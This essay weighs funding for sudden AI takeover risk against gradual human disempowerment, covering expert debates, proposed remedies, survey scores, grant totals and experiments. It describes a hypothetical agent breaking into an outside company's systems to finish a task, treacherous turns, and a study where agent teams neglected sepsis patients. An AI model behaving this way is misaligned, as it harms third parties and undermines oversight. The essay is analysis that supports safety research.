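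His economic argument is that people would lose their wages but keep their property. They would own the companies and machines, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems were paid at all, competition between easily copied workers would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Kulveit answers that property rights and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them. Davidson points out that this is already true. Duvenaud seems right to respond that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she has no wages to live on. The end of wages would therefore leave people far more exposed to the state than they are now, although this doesn't show how likely the state is to abuse its position.

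Duvenaud adds, less persuasively, that the law keeps most Americans and Canadians from investing in the leading AI companies. Another participant replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concludes that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, an outcome he already expects.

On culture, Davidson expects human customers to keep AI-made media and ideas in check because they will have the money. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no economic power, which influence what Elon Musk thinks. The objection holds, because spending cannot be an independent check on a product that shapes the buyer's preferences. It shows that culture could drift a long way, but it doesn't show that the drift would lead people to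 surrender power, which Musk has not done in Kulveit's example.

Davidson's strongest argument concerns the people at the top. He asks why a few dozen leaders of states and AI companies, with honest superintelligent advisers to warn them, would compete until they had lost everything. Kulveit thinks the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve those institutions more than they direct them. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a monarch who no longer has any real say over them. But another commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers through quiet drift. Charles I was executed, parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. If this is the right precedent, the last stage of disempowerment would look much more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

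Krueger suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI systems take over afterwards, or might fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. He argues that each leader who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later, and he sees this already happening in the AI arms race. The pressure is real, but today's race does not show that leaders would keep racing after honest advisers warned them they would lose everything. Krueger's argument weakens Davidson's doubt about this extreme version but does not remove it.

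Krueger also complains that Davidson tests the economy, culture and the state separately, when the paper's argument is that losses in one cause losses in the others. Davidson asks why three systems that start out serving people would not keep each other doing so. Mutual reinforcement strengthens whichever trend is already under way, so something else has to start the decline. Krueger suggests competition could start it, because companies may deploy less safe systems that perform better even after somebody has invented safe ones. Davidson accepts that competition could lead people to hand power to misaligned AI, but would call that a misalignment problem.

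Much of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees that the scenario requires misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but not if it means only that AI does roughly what its developer wants.

When dividing a budget, how the catastrophe unfolds matters more than the definition. Suppose mildly misaligned systems that never seek power erode human influence over 50 years. Davidson would attribute this to misalignment, but it counts as accumulative risk because it has no abrupt event. He calls this version distinct and worth some consideration, and he found it more convincing than he expected once he had built the best case for it. He also finds it much more plausible that market forces would disempower most people while a small elite kept control, without a coup. His factor of ten applies only to the case in which alignment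 is solved and even the elite loses power, so a funder who used it to divide the whole accumulative risk by ten would be misreading him.

### Why the two probabilities are hard to compare

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". An estimate on that basis applies only if no sudden catastrophe comes first. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 per cent chance of a sudden catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance of a gradual one if the sudden one never comes. The overall chance of a gradual catastrophe is then 40 per cent of the remaining 70, or 28 per cent. Two people who share this belief might report it as 40 per cent and 28 per cent, and a reader would think they disagreed. A foundation that treats the sudden risk as fixed should use 28 per cent.

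One pathway can also lead into the other, so the total for each depends on how mixed cases are counted. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to exclude from the third scenario any future in which one of the two takeover scenarios also occurred. Duvenaud's most likely future, a long loss of influence followed by something like a coup, would probably have counted as a takeover under that rule. It may well count as accumulative if the test is whether humanity would have survived the final event without the earlier damage. The same forecast would then raise q in one table and p in another. The two leading risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey, dangerous capabilities and weapons, also overlap, since an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could belong to either.

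A gradual loss may also have no clear date. Duvenaud expects the first stage to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services, and possibly to last a long time. The frightening stage begins when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce again. Others may then consider it "criminally decadent" to let a family keep an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Even if that happens in 2130, the catastrophe could count as having occurred by 2100 if people had already lost the power to change course. But nobody may be able to identify when they lost it, even afterwards. Forecasts with a deadline will tend to miss risks of this kind, so the foundation should ask forecasters about the point of no return instead of the final harm.

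### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. To see what we can learn from such an incident, suppose an agent with a routine task breaks into an outside company's systems because that is the quickest way to finish.

A case like this is evidence for two assumptions behind decisive risk, that capable systems will sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend and that they can get past real defences. Anyone who doubted either assumption should now consider a sudden catastrophe more likely, but someone who already accepted both, as the anonymous grantmaker presumably did, has less reason to change their estimate. A takeover would also require a system to pursue its own goal over a long period and hide it from the people watching, and recklessly completing an assigned task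 is weak evidence that a system would do this.

In Kasirzadeh's version of accumulative risk, each break-in would be one of the small disruptions that she expects to add up. Whether they do depends on how quickly institutions repair the damage and learn from it, which we can't learn from a list of incidents. The break-ins are even weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems take over people's roles by doing their jobs well. Better evidence would be a falling share of income from work, or officials who can no longer overrule the systems that advise them. Neither produces an incident report, so a funder who relies mainly on disclosed incidents will gradually give more weight to decisive risk, even if both dangers are growing equally fast.

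### Severity

So far the calculation has treated the two catastrophes as equally bad. That is reasonable if both end in extinction, but a gradual loss of control could end in many other ways. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions might look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Humanity might also choose to leave the future to AI systems that it regards as worthy descendants. Davidson even thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be. People are therefore more likely to lose control than to suffer a catastrophe by losing it.

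A more radical view is that even a future without human control or human values might be fine. It would seem alien to people today, but so would the present to a medieval peasant, and its inhabitants might deserve more moral concern than humans do. Duvenaud, who has heard this objection as a charge that he lacks moral imagination, replies that it would be surprising if the best possible future required everybody now alive to die or have a terrible time. If humans keep control, they can still make room for other kinds of beings, whereas competition could produce a future that nobody would have chosen. He expects competition to favour "locust-like" beings that grow for the sake of growth. These beings might be admirable, but in that case nothing people do now matters much, so he concentrates on the case in which they are not admirable.

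The argument from competition is the strong part of this reply, because a process that selects only for growth has no tendency to preserve happiness, or even consciousness. 80,000 Hours also worries about successors that have no experiences at all. That a future would look alien and wrong to us is weak evidence against it, as the medieval peasant illustrates. Concentrating on the bad case is sensible for somebody deciding how to reduce gradual risk, but a funder comparing gradual risk with decisive risk still has to discount the gradual risk by the chance that the outcome would be good. That chance is small for the paperclip maximiser, so it needs little discount.

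How large the discount should be depends partly on whose interests count. Duvenaud thinks concern for people alive today and for the long-run future lead to basically the same conclusion. Davidson's best case for gradual disempowerment suggests otherwise. In it, people need not die, but their AI systems divert more than 99 per cent of what they produce to ends of no value to anybody, and humanity loses its chance to do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe. The people living through this might be comfortable, but for a funder who cares about the long-run future, it is almost as bad as extinction.

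Suppose, with invented figures, that humans have a 20 per cent chance of gradually losing control. A quarter of those futures turn out well, half are comfortable for people but waste nearly all of the long-run potential, and a quarter end in extinction. A funder concerned only with people alive today would put the risk of accumulative catastrophe at 5 per cent, and one concerned with the long-run future would put it at about 15 per cent. If both put the chance of sudden extinction at 10 per cent and consider the two risks equally tractable, the first would want a third of the field's money spent on accumulative risk and the second would want 60 per cent.

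## Which kind of risk is easier to reduce?

A funder who thinks a gradual catastrophe is more likely than a sudden one may still do more good by working against the sudden one, if the same money removes a much larger share of that risk. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, sketched an argument for this in an online discussion:

1. The more gradual AI progress is, the more other dangers matter relative to alignment failures. Garfinkel has in mind instability and "bad attractor states", conditions that the world tends to slide into and cannot easily leave.
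2. Alignment failures are probably more tractable than these other dangers. Some amount of research would be enough to prevent them, even if that amount is very large.
3. Avoiding some bad attractor states might take stable international institutions far stronger than any that have existed. There might be structural barriers to this that no amount of research or insight could overcome.
4. It is therefore at least plausible that safety and governance researchers should concentrate on something close to a "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than anything around it, even if other scenarios are more likely.

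Garfinkel acknowledges that some work would help in several scenarios, and that working on present-day problems builds skills and reputations. He also admits a "not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with the conclusion, but he is comfortable recommending more effort to find out how likely the other risks are and how tractable the different ways of influencing them might be.

### Enough research, or stronger institutions?

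For a budget, tractability means the share of the risk that a given proportional increase in spending would remove. Alignment isn't necessarily tractable in this sense just because some amount of research would solve it. A trillion dollars might be certain to solve a problem on which another $100 million would make little progress. Researchers also have to finish before anyone builds a dangerous system, and companies then have to use their findings, even if less safe systems perform better. Reducing decisive risk may therefore also require agreements between rivals, and Garfinkel sees the same kind of obstacle to reducing gradual risk.

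His point about institutions fits some accumulative dangers better than others. One country can harden its power grid or stress-test its social systems without waiting for the rest, so work to prevent the kind of collapse Kasirzadeh describes can start small. Gradual disempowerment is harder to prevent, because a country that kept its people in charge could lose out to rival states. Even there, Garfinkel says only that barriers might exist, so funders should not give up on reducing gradual risks.

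Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts the chance of a decisive catastrophe at 5 per cent and of an accumulative one at 15 per cent. She is 70 per cent sure that structural barriers make accumulative work useless, and thinks it would otherwise be as tractable as decisive work, so its expected tractability is 30 per cent that of decisive work. Under logarithmic returns, the ideal split between decisive and accumulative work is 5 × 1 to 15 × 0.3, or 5 to 4.5, which gives accumulative work about 47 per cent of the field's money. If she were 95 per cent sure of the barriers, its share would fall to 13 per cent. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore holds only with near-certainty about the barriers or a large advantage for technical research even without them.

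A similar disagreement came up in the comments on the post announcing Forethought's launch. A team member wrote that plans to avoid gradual disempowerment were within the organisation's scope, but was less convinced that working on them was valuable, partly because it seemed "particularly hard to steer the course of history away" from the bad outcomes. Krueger replied that the problem is neglected now, "could require a lot of work to become tractable", and seems important enough to deserve that work.

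Krueger treats tractability as something that early research can change, which is reasonable for a field this young. But the value of that research still depends on its chance of success. If $50 million of preparatory research has a 10 per cent chance of finding a workable remedy, it is worth a tenth as much as research certain to find one, and if it has no chance, it is worth nothing, however bad the catastrophe. Krueger also argues that foreseeing the danger will not be enough to stop it, because it results from social dilemmas, in which people acting in their own interest leave everyone worse off. This is a good reason to think the problem will not solve itself, but also a reason to fear that work on it will fail.

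The Forethought member suggested, though very unsure, that the more plausible these scenarios are, the better it would be for a single project, perhaps a multilateral one, rather than many companies and countries, to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do practically any mental work a person can). Such a project would need much the kind of institution that Garfinkel suspects nobody can build.

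Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, concedes that its topic is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its makers. His comparison concerns how much useful work a grant could buy today, so it is weak evidence of what a grant could buy once the field has had time to develop.

### Three proposals from a sceptic

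Some proposals are already specific enough to assess. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, by Redwood Research safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, recommends three. Greenblatt says he spent about an hour and a half on the post. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use “the intelligence curse” to mean the idea that states and companies will stop caring about people they don't need. Greenblatt doubts that it would disempower all humans, but he finds it quite plausible that a small group would end up with most of the power. He worries more about misalignment.

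Greenblatt first proposes mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to give outsiders the access they need to customise a model and try to align it differently, including through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. Outside inspectors would check that the access was real. Alternatively, companies would hand their models to secure third parties, who would provide the access. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its users, while the original developer still made a profit. He compares this to telecoms and utilities, where some rules separate the network from the services that run on it. The arrangement would still need a safeguard to stop people using the models to make bioweapons.

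Success would mean that an independent firm could retrain one of the best available models to serve its customers, even where this hurt the developer. A regulator could measure this quite well by commissioning such a firm to try and by counting how many others offer the service. It is less clear whether this access would keep power from concentrating. One commenter objects that AI companies gain power from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that access to fine-tuning changes neither. Another replies that competition between fine-tuning firms could push prices down and take some of the profit. To address the difference in model quality, Greenblatt suggests that companies release models more often, which would narrow the gap between the models they use themselves and those available to everyone else.

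His second proposal is to give every person an AI representative that would advise them on their interests and act for them when told to. It might invest their savings as skilfully as a bank would, or warn them that voters were about to lose control of a democracy. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly solve the problem if it came early enough. His critics doubt both the timing and the power of such representatives. One argues that while AI is too weak to make up for a user's lack of skill, an ordinary person with an AI adviser will lose to the legal teams of large corporations, which will have AI advisers too. By the time AI is good enough for the user's skill not to matter, the critic says, that person will already have lost. Somebody would also have to pay for the representatives, and a government that did so could require them to put the law above their users' instructions, then change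 the law to suit itself.

The same critic asks what a representative could do for a menial worker whom robots outclass at everything, since good advice would not give the worker anything to bargain with. Another commenter asks what would happen if each citizen had a model like GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of far better ones, and expects the government's systems would simply persuade the citizen's representative to agree with them.

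The bargaining objection holds if people have already lost their jobs, savings and votes. Greenblatt's proposal is aimed at the years before that, when most people can still vote and strike, many own assets, and they could use this leverage to secure lasting rights. The objection about timing is harder to answer, and Greenblatt says it is unclear whether good advisers would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened. But the critic treats those in power as a single side. As another commenter points out, governments, parties and companies compete with one another, and some would have reasons to defend a system that others wanted to corrupt.

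Researchers could measure some of this soon. They could have people with little expertise negotiate against professionals, with AI help on both sides, and record how much of the novices' usual disadvantage disappears. They could then repeat the test with a weaker model on the novices' side to see how much unequal AI help matters. It would take years to observe whether ordinary people across society keep their share of wealth and political influence.

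Greenblatt's third proposal is to raise public awareness through transparency, frequent releases and demonstrations of what AI can do, so that people negotiate while they still have power. Polls can measure awareness, but the proposal would succeed only if people got something in return for their support, such as a legal claim on AI profits. Greenblatt thinks AI progress may be too fast for this to help much, and that it is more promising if progress is slower.

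These three proposals would help even without an international institution stronger than any yet built. A large jurisdiction such as the European Union could impose interoperability alone, and a charity could pay for the first trials of AI representatives. But the proposals are partial remedies, because a country that adopted all three could still come under pressure from rivals that had not.

Kulveit and colleagues suggested more conventional measures, including progressive taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight, and stronger democratic processes. Governments can easily measure tax revenue, but officials can comply with an oversight rule while approving whatever the system recommends. A better test of oversight would be to plant known errors among the recommendations and record how many the officials catch and overrule. Greenblatt thinks redistribution and the defence of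 democracy are good causes, but probably less effective to work on now than his own three.

### Research that would have to come first

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, published a list of research projects in May 2025 that might lead to one. He mostly leaves open how anybody would know that a project had succeeded, but a funder could use tests like these:

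| Project | What success could look like | Could a funder measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how gradual disempowerment interacts with coups, misalignment and other dangers | A forecast of which remedies help against several dangers | Poorly, until events test the forecast |
| Answer the main counterarguments | Both sides agree on what each objection assumes | Fairly well, by asking them |
| Explain causes other than competition | An account of what would still go wrong without it | Poorly |
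| Describe good futures | Goals for the next three years that are specific enough to miss | Well for those goals, hardly at all for the distant future |
| Examine how stable property rights, law and other foundations are | Known conditions under which they fail | Fairly well, against history |
| Study historical parallels, such as the Meiji Restoration | Explanations that also fit cases the researcher did not use | Fairly well |
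| Develop indicators of human influence | Early warnings that governments act on | Well for single indicators, less well for the whole |
| Simulate societies of AI agents | Results that recur across models and match real groups | Well inside the simulation |
| Understand how AI systems come to have goals | Correct predictions of when a model will pursue one | Well, by experiment |
| Build a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other | A formal explanation of why the US constitution does not lead to centralised power | Poorly |
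| Build tools for bargaining, mediation and collective decisions | Lasting agreements that people would otherwise have missed | Well, in trials |
| Design AI that complements people | People working with AI outperform AI alone | Well, with benchmarks |

Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of these research questions in 10 to 20 hours. If he is right, the first small grants could achieve a lot, although such progress is still several steps away from reducing the risk of catastrophe. He is less hopeful about the theory of civilisations, and guesses that it will have to wait for well-aligned AI. His guess supports Garfinkel's view of the hardest part of the problem.

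A project can also meet its own goal without reducing the risk. Greenblatt raises this objection to work on AI that complements people, arguing that companies already have huge incentives to build it and that the investment it attracts would speed up AI progress, so the period in which human work remains valuable might not last any longer. Douglas replies that the period when people with AI outperform AI alone is crucial for useful work, and that lengthening it would be very valuable. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger for now, because nobody has shown that complementary tools delay full automation, and the benchmark in the table could not show this either.

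Developing indicators is more promising, and it is the project Douglas most wishes he could do himself. He wants a varied set, some allowance for things that matter but are hard to measure, and safeguards against people gaming the numbers. Governments may have their own reasons to reduce people's influence, so the choice of indicators would be political from the start. He expects red tape against disempowerment to fail in the long run but considers it crucial in the short run, and such rules need thresholds that officials can observe.

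Researchers have begun trying to measure gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud points to plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of lost autonomy in real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, they found patterns of users' autonomy being undermined, and the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is useful evidence about individuals, but people can rely too heavily on chatbots while voters keep control of parliament, and the reverse is just as possible.

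### How tractable is technical safety work?

There is more evidence on the technical side, though it supports Garfinkel less than it first appears to. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked experts to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The survey ranked areas by the product of their two average scores. Of the 53 respondents, 52 scored at least one area 4 or higher on both.

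Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Tests for deception and scheming scored 4.75 and 4.25, and monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 and 4.22. Methods meant to make systems safe did worse on tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to extract the information a model holds, scored 3.25, and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 2.75. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. The experts were more confident that money would help people recognise a dangerous system than build a safe one. Recognising the danger prevents a catastrophe only if the developer or a government then acts on it, which again depends on institutions.

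These rankings are rough. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and about 90 per cent of the 515 researchers invited did not take part. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in the areas concerned and asked them to rate what they knew best, so many of them probably judged whether their own field deserved more money. The survey closed in March 2025, a long time ago in this field. It deliberately excluded governance and research on social factors. Nobody gave work on accumulative risk comparable scores, so the survey cannot show that technical work is more tractable.

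Interpretability illustrates both the difficulty of technical work and its main advantage. The few survey respondents who rated a mechanistic understanding of how language models reason gave it 5.00 for importance but only 3.50 for tractability. Validating and applying interpretability methods, a more practical aim, scored 4.00 for tractability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes his team's move towards more practical work. The team now tests its ideas on today's models, using tasks that stand in for important safety problems. One influence on him was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

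If fully understanding these models is as hard as the scores suggest, and safety depends on it, the field may not have time to do the "very large" amount of research Garfinkel describes. But a team that can test its ideas on today's models can find out fairly quickly which ones work and drop the others. This fast feedback makes a research budget more productive even when the original goal is out of reach. Work on institutions usually lacks it, because a reform can take a decade to show results and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

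### Experiments on teams of agents

Some problems that arise between systems do allow quick experiments. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of AI agents can act less safely than one agent running on the same model. In a standard team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so meeting the first goal meant an average cost of at least $1,445, and the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

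The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times, on five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changes to the team. The table gives their estimates of the effects across all five models, and how much of each gain they could attribute to three behaviours by any of the agents: testing the complete program, noticing harm to patients, and trying to fix it.

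| Set-up | Gain in share of cases caught, over the standard team | Part of the gain explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

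The combination of a safety lead and a safety document was the most reliable. The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document set out the safety requirements before the manager divided up the work, and seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more. Without the document, the lead worked unevenly on two of the models. Reviewers did not reliably help, even when instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

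Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. The evidence for this on the sepsis task is good but not conclusive, because an AI model judged the behaviours from transcripts, and runs in which an agent tested the program may also have differed in other ways. The gaps were smaller on a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The lead and document together were again the most reliable remedy. When teams of agents wrote consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score above the single agent's.

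These results give the foundation with $100 million less reason to think that research can solve only problems inside a single model. Every comparison used the same models, so the failure came from how the team worked. The researchers could measure that failure, test explanations for it and find a remedy that mostly worked across tasks. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey also rated ways of measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability, close to the scores for the best-rated technical areas.

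But the agents in these experiments were cooperating on a shared task, whereas gradual disempowerment comes largely from competition between companies and states. A remedy for neglected responsibility may do little against a rival who gains from the harm. The person running nine agents can also appoint a safety lead with one instruction. A government could require the companies and agencies under its authority to do something similar, and experiments could help it choose the rules. Nobody has that authority over competing states, and Garfinkel's doubt about institutions remains strongest there.

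## Which kind of work is more neglected?

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropic funding for the whole field had totalled less than $5 billion by mid-2026. It reasons that Coefficient had given away over $6 billion by then, more than half of it to other causes, and that no other AI safety funder was nearly as large.

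These totals combine work on sudden and gradual catastrophe. The foundation with $100 million needs a separate total for each, because a dollar usually achieves more where others have spent less. Very few people work on gradual disempowerment under that name. But if we count everyone who works on some part of the problem, more work may be going into gradual catastrophe than sudden catastrophe.

### Money and people

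Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough, because funders sometimes give through one another, so some money is counted twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million is a target from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Even if the true 2026 total is $400 million lower, it will still be more than twice the 2025 total.

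A few large grants make up much of this money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million for alignment research, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes either to make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in, or to find out why alignment is hard. The full grant is bigger than the combined 2026 giving that Manifund expects from three well-known funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The grant doesn't appear in Coefficient's public grants database.

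Estimates of how many people work in the field are just as rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical research and 500 in other work, such as governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One reader objected that the count left out dozens of organisations. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone, and that only tens of people work on many other risks.

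A lot of governance work aims to prevent a takeover, so the 500 non-technical workers do not all work on accumulative risk. 80,000 Hours' profile of the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues described gives a better indication of how few specialists there are. It lists only four organisations where somebody might do relevant research, and one of them, Coefficient, is mainly a funder.

The other three probably could not use another $50 million well next year, so this side may lack people more than money. Funders are short of people too. The 13 funders in the bulletin have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. An unfamiliar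 proposal on tax law or the civil service probably takes longer to assess than another alignment grant, so busy grantmakers have a reason to put it off.

### Sorting the grants

A grants database could in principle show how much money goes to work on sudden catastrophe and how much to work on gradual catastrophe. Manifund's database, Trace, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. But it can't yet provide a reliable figure for the share that goes to gradual risks. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Some entries are estimates of everything a funder has given. For example, Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million but itemises only 9 per cent of it, so the rest can't be sorted by purpose.

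Even with accurate labels, some grants would be hard to classify as work on sudden or gradual catastrophe. For example, the label "power concentration" could cover both. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse as separate routes to that outcome, and its author wishes the field understood their relative importance better. Similarly, SFF recommended $31.2 million through a Freedom track in 2026, and a grant for freedom could aim to prevent either a sudden coup or a slow loss of rights.

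Some of the biggest commitments to work close to accumulative risk come from funders who don't describe their work in terms of existential risk. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a coalition of ten foundations that will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, work, education, the arts and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* names some of the coalition's first grant recipients, from May 2026. In the same month, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to work on the economic effects of AI. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, say the money should help build "secure and abundant economic futures".

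The table sorts a few of these grants and programmes by their main aim. Funding counts as decisive if it is meant to stop a dangerous AI system from causing a sudden catastrophe. It counts as accumulative if it is meant to protect people's influence, or institutions that many smaller harms could wear down. A mixed programme, unlike shared work, pays for separate projects of each kind.

| Grant or programme | Amount | Purpose | Side |
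|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient to Resolution | $160 million, partly conditional | Alignment research | Decisive |
| Coefficient to Redwood Research | Over $70 million in two years | Keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control | Decisive |
| SFF inspection prize | $5 million to $20 million | Safety inspections between rival AI companies | Decisive |
| Call for proposals by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | Up to $10 million | Safety of interacting AI systems | Shared |
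| GTR AI Safety Fund | €50 million over three to seven years | Many dangers, from loss of control to gradual effects on social behaviour | Mixed |
| OpenAI Foundation's economic programme | $250 million initially | Economic security as AI changes work | Accumulative |
| Humanity AI to TechEquity | $500,000 | Making technology companies answerable for shared prosperity | Accumulative |

These examples are too few to give a percentage, but they show that how much work counts as accumulative depends heavily on the sorting rule. A funder who counted only projects on how harms compound into an existential catastrophe would probably remove the last two rows, while the first three would stay.

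### Who counts?

Labour economists study how automation affects wages, and competition authorities try to stop a few companies from controlling a market. Both work on parts of gradual disempowerment, usually without using the term. Their spending on it is hard to measure because, for example, an official who investigates mergers may deal with AI for only part of the year. But public budgets for this kind of work are probably far larger than all spending explicitly labelled as work on gradual disempowerment.

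This changes the calculation greatly. Suppose decisive work receives $1.5 billion a year, work explicitly labelled as being about gradual disempowerment receives $20 million, and public bodies spend another $3 billion on relevant work. These three figures are invented. Humanity AI adds an average of $100 million a year, and the OpenAI Foundation adds $250 million if it spends its initial commitment in one year. The table assumes logarithmic returns and treats the two risks as equally likely and equally tractable.

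| What counts as accumulative work | Spending per year | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|
| Work on gradual disempowerment by name | $20 million | Accumulative, by 75 times |
| The same, plus the two foundation programmes | $370 million | Accumulative, by 4.1 times |
| The same, plus public bodies | $3.37 billion | Decisive, by 2.2 times |
| As in the row above, but with each indirect dollar counted as 10 cents | $355 million | Accumulative, by 4.2 times |

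The last row seems the most sensible way to count. A study of call centre wages may help somebody design a better policy against disempowerment, but it does much less per dollar than work on the problem itself. The right discount is hard to choose, though. If each indirect dollar counted as 50 cents, decisive work would have a slight advantage again. The foundation would learn more by asking a few regulators and labour economists what their work would do to keep people in control than by searching for more grants to count.

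Decisive work has to be counted broadly too. The $1.5 billion excludes the large amount of alignment research that AI companies do themselves. Resolution says its grant is meant to bring independent research closer to parity with theirs. Nvidia has also committed computing worth $250 million over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. If including such spending doubled the decisive total, the balance in every row would shift towards accumulative work by a factor of two.

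Coefficient already uses a version of the broad count in a neighbouring area. In Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that it spends money on American democracy, and that one reason it doesn't spend more is that the cause is less neglected. That is a fair reason to stay out of election work that many other groups already do, but a weak one for ignoring what happens to a democracy when the state no longer needs its citizens' labour, unless those groups also work on that.

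### Present and future neglect

The value of a grant made now depends partly on how much others will spend before the danger arrives. Suppose donors have so far spent $950 million on decisive risk and $50 million on accumulative risk. If the two risks are equally likely and equally tractable, the next dollar appears to do 19 times as much good when spent on accumulative risk. But if total spending will reach $2 billion for decisive risk and $1.9 billion for accumulative risk while there is still time to act, nearly all of that advantage disappears, because later donors would have paid for most of the same projects anyway.

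Some early projects become more valuable if a lot of money arrives later. If $10 million of research today makes $2 billion of later spending 2 per cent more effective, it does as much good as an extra $40 million spent later. Training specialists and developing indicators of human influence could have this effect. A funder who expects public alarm to bring in money should therefore pay for preparation now and let later donors fund the projects that anyone could start then.

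There is some reason to expect gradual harms to cause public alarm, since people have years to notice them and demand action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. Spending on other global risks follows a similar pattern. According to 80,000 Hours, climate change receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics, which may be more destructive.

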